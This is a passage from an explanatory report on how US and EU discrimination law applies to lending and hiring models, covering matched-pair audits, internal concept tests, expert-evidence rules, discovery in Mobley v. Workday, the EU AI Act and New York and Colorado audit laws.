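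Using an inexact proxy for ethnicity can still be direct discrimination in the EU if ethnicity was the reason for the treatment. *CHEZ* (2015) concerned an electricity company that mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, where residents could not read them, but at 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it was preventing tampering. The European Court of Justice left the decision to the Bulgarian court, but held that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons connected with the ethnicity of most residents. The company's belief that Roma people were mainly responsible for the tampering could be evidence of such reasons. The complainant ran a shop in the district and was not Roma herself, so a White applicant in the bank's eastern postcode might also have a claim.

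In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023) apply these cases to models and dispute the common assumption that algorithmic bias is nearly always indirect. A model that marks down graduates of women's colleges, as Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool reportedly did, disadvantages only women, which resembles *Dekker*. A model might also combine several harmless-looking inputs into an internal quantity that matches sex exactly, although no single input does. They also argue that a model trained on prejudiced human decisions can carry that prejudice into new decisions, which may then be direct discrimination too.

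Their argument is strongest for exact matches. Most of the proxies that researchers have measured are inexact, as is the bank's eastern postcode. The likely classification of some typical cases is:

| What the model does | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Uses postcode because the bank wants to avoid Black borrowers | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| Learns to use postcode without anyone intending it | Probably disparate impact, where the law still allows such a claim | Probably indirect discrimination |
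| Marks down graduates of women's colleges | Unsettled without evidence of purpose | Arguably direct discrimination |
| Uses income to predict repayment | Disparate impact at most, and usually justified | Indirect discrimination at most, and usually justified |

American car-loan borrowers harmed by a postcode effect that a model has learned have lost the most from the federal changes. They must now persuade a court that the effect is disparate treatment, rely on state law, or wait for the lawsuits over Regulation B to be decided.

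## Would either test count as evidence of discrimination?

To prove disparate treatment, a borrower needs evidence that race affected the decision. A matched-pair audit can provide it, especially if the auditor tests the borrower's own application. An internal concept test is harder to use in court, but it may help show that a neutral-looking input served as a stand-in for race.

| What a claimant may need to show | Matched-pair audit | Internal concept test |
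|---|---|---|
| Race changed the decision | Strong evidence, for the signal it varies | Supporting evidence |
| Race influenced the score | Strong evidence, if the auditor can see scores | Some evidence, if activations stay within their normal range |
| Someone intended to discriminate | Only if they knew the result and kept using the model | Only if they knew the result and kept using the model |
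| A practice harms one group more | Little | Little |
| A neutral input stood in for race | Shows that the input matters, but not why | Its most useful role |
| A less harmful alternative exists | Can compare models | Can suggest a modified model |

### Did race change this decision?

Suppose a lender refuses a Black applicant who scored 62 against a cut-off of 70. The applicant's expert runs the same application through the same version of the model under a typically White name, and the score rises to 71. This comparison is close to the test in *Bostock*, and the applicant can use it to rebut the lender's explanation that the score was merely too low.

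The lender's best reply is that the model may have responded to the social class the name suggests. The applicant can answer this by testing names that differ in class but not in race. The lender might also say that an employee made the final decision. The applicant must then show that the employee would have approved an application with a score of 71.

An audit of invented applications is much weaker evidence about one person. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, the hiring model rejected 730 applications under the Black name and would have accepted 60 of those under the White name. Even if real applicants resemble the test files, the chance that a particular rejected Black applicant lost the job because of the name is 60/730, or about 8 percent. A civil claimant normally has to prove that their claim is more likely than not to be true.

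Randomness complicates even a test of the claimant's own file. Suppose the model accepts the file in 20 percent of runs under the Black name and 70 percent under the White name. If b and w are those two rates, the probability that a rejected Black applicant would have succeeded under the White name is at least

(w − b) / (1 − b) = (0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 62.5 percent.

If the White name succeeded in only 40 percent of runs, the minimum would be 25 percent. So the expert needs to run each version many times, with the original settings. California's employment regulations require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, but an old application is of limited use if the vendor has deleted the model that scored it.

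A general audit is more useful in a case about an employer's whole system. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once the government proves a regular practice of discrimination, the employer must show that it rejected individual applicants for lawful reasons. Claimants in a class action can use the same approach. They could point out that 60 of the 300 files accepted with a White applicant's name were rejected with a Black applicant's name. The employer would reply that 30 decisions changed in the other direction, and that invented files don't establish a regular practice towards real people.

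### Why a matched pair says little about disparate impact

An employer can't answer a disparate impact claim with a matched-pair audit that finds no difference, because disparate impact depends on the outcomes of real applicants, whose qualifications differ. A model that required a high-school diploma, as Duke Power did in *Griggs*, would give identical answers to any two files that differed only in name. But with the graduation rates in that case, Black men would pass at 35% of the rate for White men.

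The opposite mistake is to apply the four-fifths rule to the results of an audit. In Gao and colleagues' hiring study, changing the name changed GPT-3.5-turbo's decision in 5.8 percent of pairs, but the model's acceptance rate for Black names was still about 0.98 times the rate for White names, above the rule's 0.80 threshold. Yashwant and colleagues include a four-fifths ratio among the nine measures in their audit tool, calculated from how many candidates stay on the shortlist after a demographic detail is added. This ratio is a reasonable summary of an audit, but a court would want the ratio of selection rates among actual applicants.

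Their own demonstration shows why one measure isn't enough. It used 100 invented candidates, five jobs and nine demographic changes, such as a different age or place of residence. The shifts in scores and shortlists stayed within the tool's limits, but two measures of the ranking gave borderline results. One of those results was for the neutral résumés, which had no demographic detail added, so a borderline result is not necessarily a sign of bias.

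### Could an internal test show that an input stood in for race?

Suppose an applicant who attended Morehouse, a historically Black college, scores lower than an otherwise identical applicant from Emory. The employer says the model was judging the colleges' academic programmes. The applicant's expert uses texts that never mention colleges to find a race direction in the model. When the expert neutralises that direction, the difference in scores disappears. This suggests that the college affected the score through a signal for race. Karvonen and Marks's hiring study suggested the same, although the gap there was reversed.

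The employer's best reply is that the direction may mix race with income or prestige, so neutralising it removed more than race. The expert would then have to show that neutralising income and prestige directions of the same length doesn't remove the difference. The employer could also rely on *Hazen Paper*, in which the Supreme Court treated a correlated characteristic as separate from the protected one. Even a convincing internal test would not show that anyone chose the college as a proxy for race. In Europe, a criterion that exactly matches a protected characteristic can be direct discrimination even if nobody chose it for that purpose. The test could therefore support Adams-Prassl and colleagues' argument about models that combine harmless inputs into a quantity that matches sex.

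A gap that appears only under steering would help a claimant less. In Tripathy and Buckmann's study, the mortgage model treated matched applicants almost equally until the researchers pushed its activations much further than a name usually does. A claimant could argue that the lender had ignored a known risk, particularly as small changes to the instructions could also produce bias. The lender has the better argument about past decisions, which is that it never used those instructions and nobody has identified an applicant who was treated differently.

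A claimant might also use an internal test to propose a less harmful alternative. If neutralising a race signal reduced a model's disparate impact without making it worse at predicting job performance, the employer would have to explain why it refused to adopt the change. But the claimant's expert would need real job performance data to show that the predictions hadn't got worse, since a general knowledge test doesn't measure how well a model selects employees.

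### How courts have treated testers

American courts have decades of experience with matched pairs of people, mostly in housing cases. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a Black tester and a White tester asked the same company about apartments near Richmond, Virginia. The company told the Black tester that nothing was available and told the White tester about vacancies. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue even though she never meant to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing. The White tester had no such claim because the company had told him the truth.

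*Havens* decided who may sue, but not what testers' reports can prove. Real home-seekers can use these reports to support their own claims. In *Richardson v. Howard* (1983), a federal appeals court defended the practice even though testing involves deception, and noted that testers also help honest landlords by exposing false accusations.

Whether employment testers can sue is less settled. In *Fair Employment Council v. BMC Marketing* (1994), the appeals court in Washington rejected testers' claims under both Title VII and section 1981, partly because the events predated the 1991 law that allowed damages under Title VII. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the appeals court in Chicago allowed two Black testers to sue under Title VII. It rejected their section 1981 claim because that law protects the making of contracts and the testers did not want the jobs. The Supreme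 Court took up a related case about disability and hotel websites, *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), but dismissed it as moot without deciding when testers may sue.

None of these rulings helps an invented applicant, who has no rights and can't be harmed. A software audit is therefore most useful as evidence for a real applicant or a regulator. France has gone further with human testers. Since 2006, its criminal code has allowed prosecution for discrimination even when the person discriminated against applied only to test for it.

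Regulators have also used paired testing in lending. In 2016 the CFPB and the Justice Department reached a $10.6 million settlement with BancorpSouth, a Mississippi bank. The CFPB had sent Black and White testers to ask about mortgages at the bank's branches, and alleged that staff treated the Black testers less favourably. It was the first time the CFPB had used testers to support a discrimination case. The settlement also covered other alleged practices, so it doesn't show how much weight a court would have given the testers' evidence alone.

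The bureau's current priorities make a similar case less likely. In an April 2025 memo, the bureau told its staff to pursue only cases with proven intentional racial discrimination and identified victims. Matched pairs can reveal differences in treatment, but an audit that uses invented borrowers can't identify actual victims.

### Would a court admit an internal test?

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering expert evidence in federal court must show that, more likely than not, the evidence will help the court, rests on enough data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) lists questions for judging reliability: whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant experts accept it. A judge can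 admit the evidence without a good answer to every question.

A matched-pair audit should hold up fairly well as evidence of discrimination. The statistics are standard, the other side can repeat the test, and researchers have used the design for decades. A defendant would do better to challenge the particular names and files used in the audit than the method.

An internal concept test meets the testability factor well. Researchers have tried such methods on networks with planted flaws and compared them with real edits to a text, although the results were mixed. The method has also been published and peer reviewed. Its error rate is a bigger problem, because it depends on the model, layer, concept examples and statistical test, and TCAV scores can vary from one run to the next.

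An expert could measure the test's error rates on the model in dispute. Suppose the expert runs the full procedure on 200 details, such as the day of the week an application was submitted, after confirming that changing them doesn't affect the model's decision. If the test reports an effect for 30 of them, its false-positive rate is 15 percent. If the expert also trains 50 copies of the model to rely on race and the test detects 40, its detection rate is 80 percent.

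These rates affect how much a positive result should persuade a court. If half of comparable models relied on race, 84 percent of positive results would be correct:

(0.80 × 0.50) / (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50) = 0.84.

If only one in ten relied on race, the figure would be 37 percent. The copies may be easier to detect than a model that learned its bias from old data, so the true detection rate could be lower.

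There is no common standard for choosing the layer, examples or steering strength. An expert could be challenged for trying 20 layers and reporting the worst, or for steering beyond the normal range. Both sides could agree on the settings before seeing any results, or each could run the test on the other's examples. Cyberey and colleagues propose setting the requirement before the test, but someone must still choose how much sensitivity is acceptable.

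Whether a court accepts evidence from a concept test depends on what the expert claims. Many researchers use concept directions, so a court might accept that a model encodes gender. Researchers disagree much more about when changing a model's activations shows what the model normally does. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the opinion is too great. A judge might well exclude an opinion that jumps from "strong steering changed the score" to "the lender refused this applicant because of race." The steering evidence would have a better chance of being admitted if the expert used it to explain a difference that a matched-pair audit had already found.

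Legal scholars have also questioned the value of looking inside simpler models. Gillis and Spiess (2019) trained formulas to predict mortgage default on different samples of simulated borrowers. The formulas selected different inputs but made similar predictions, so a regulator who read only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion from its inputs. *Big Data and Discrimination* recommends examining a model's results on a common set of applicants instead. An internal concept test changes a model's calculation rather than just reading it, but it faces a similar problem when retraining changes the directions.

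### Who can get inside the model?

A rejected applicant has no access to the activations that an internal concept test needs, and an employer that rents a language model from another company may not have it either. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss problems they could find with fuller access. They also want auditors to see documentation and information about how the developer built the model. Because developers worry about leaks, they suggest arrangements such as secure sites where auditors can work without taking the weights away. Cyberey and colleagues add that a developer may train a model to pass the input tests it expects without fixing the underlying bias.

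Even a matched-pair audit can be difficult for people outside the company. Job applicants usually see only a rejection, without a score, and creating fake accounts may break a website's terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create false profiles to test job websites for discrimination. A federal court in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking such terms would not by itself be a crime under the main US computer-hacking law. Companies still don't have to give researchers access under that ruling, and can close their accounts.

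A European applicant may be able to ask the company for something close to a matched-pair result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The European Court of Justice held that data protection law entitles people to a clear explanation of how such a decision used their data. The Court suggested that an explanation might be sufficient if it said how much different personal data would have changed the result. But the explanation might not cover race if the system never received the applicant's race.

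### Discovery in Mobley v. Workday

American claimants can seek evidence through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant material from the other. They may obtain little, as *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, shows. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its hiring tools. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reports that some of the rejections came within hours, and that the plaintiffs think Morehouse College on Mobley's résumé may have indicated his race.

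The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove that the software treated Morehouse as a sign of race, but they do have to show that it disadvantaged Black applicants as a group. In June 2026 Lin also allowed one plaintiff to allege that the software used medical leave as a proxy for disability, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). She did not decide whether the allegation was true.

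The plaintiffs tried to obtain Workday's own bias tests, but a magistrate judge refused their request on 29 May 2026 because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that the protection covered the testing code as well as the data and results, and that Lin upheld the decision in June. Workday did not lose the protection by saying publicly that it tests for bias, but it might if it told the court that its tests had found none. A company therefore can't safely use a clean audit as a defence while keeping the details secret.

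The magistrate judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes this to contracts under which each employer owns its data. The plaintiffs can still subpoena the employers, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some employers the plaintiffs approached told them to ask Workday. The plaintiffs won access to Workday's federal filings about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

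Plaintiffs in a similar case could still ask to test the software themselves. The federal discovery rules allow a party to test relevant material as well as copy it, and the ruling protected the lawyers' choices, not the underlying facts. A court could let an independent expert submit matched applications on the vendor's own computers and record activations there if necessary. The vendor would probably object that this was too burdensome and endangered trade secrets, but the objection is weaker for a matched-pair audit, which needs only the scores.

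On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent other applicants in a class action over race, sex, age and disability claims. Workday opposed this on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the case covers three features that two companies built with different training data, and that each employer configures them separately. An audit of one employer's setup might therefore not apply to another's. Workday also argues that employers make the decisions, and says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

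Workday adds that the plaintiffs report rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence, because people who were hired have no reason to join a lawsuit about rejection. Acceptance rates for all applicants would be more informative. The court has not decided whether the software discriminates, and the hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

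### Access under the EU's AI Act

European authorities have broader powers to investigate models. The EU's AI Act classifies most systems for hiring and consumer credit as high-risk. National authorities can demand documentation and training data for these systems, and source code in limited circumstances. Public bodies that enforce equality law can also ask for documentation. If that isn't enough, they can ask the national authority to organise technical tests, which could include a matched-pair audit.

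The duties for high-risk systems in hiring and credit were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Before then, authorities may have little of the required documentation to inspect.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, on which many hiring and lending tools are built. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules and evaluate the models through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. That wording seems broad enough to allow an internal concept test. But the Commission may evaluate a model only to check compliance with those rules or investigate large-scale risks, so a rejected applicant can't demand an evaluation to support a personal claim.

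### What do mandatory audits measure?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one, as AI Audits USA explains. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not require a matched-pair audit or an internal concept test.

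This resembles the first step of a disparate impact claim. It would detect the effect of a postcode, which a name swap leaves unchanged, but it doesn't separate that effect from differences in qualifications. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

An audit that combines data from several employers may hide a problem at one of them. Suppose employer A accepts 40 percent of 900 White applicants and 20 percent of 500 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.50. Employer B accepts 80 percent of 100 White applicants and 80 percent of 500 Black applicants. Together they accept 44 percent of White applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants, so the combined ratio suggests no disadvantage for Black applicants.

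The state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

Colorado has moved away from mandatory assessments. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess those systems every year, but the state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement drops both duties and focuses on disclosure and record-keeping, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per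 violation. It gives applicants no new right to sue, but it sets out how courts should divide fault between a model's developer and the company using it when someone sues under existing discrimination law, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the January date on 20 November. The state published revised draft rules in October. The US Chamber of Commerce, which wants a longer delay, reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the state said it would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional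 violations". A company whose model had learned to use race without anyone noticing would probably not be an early target.
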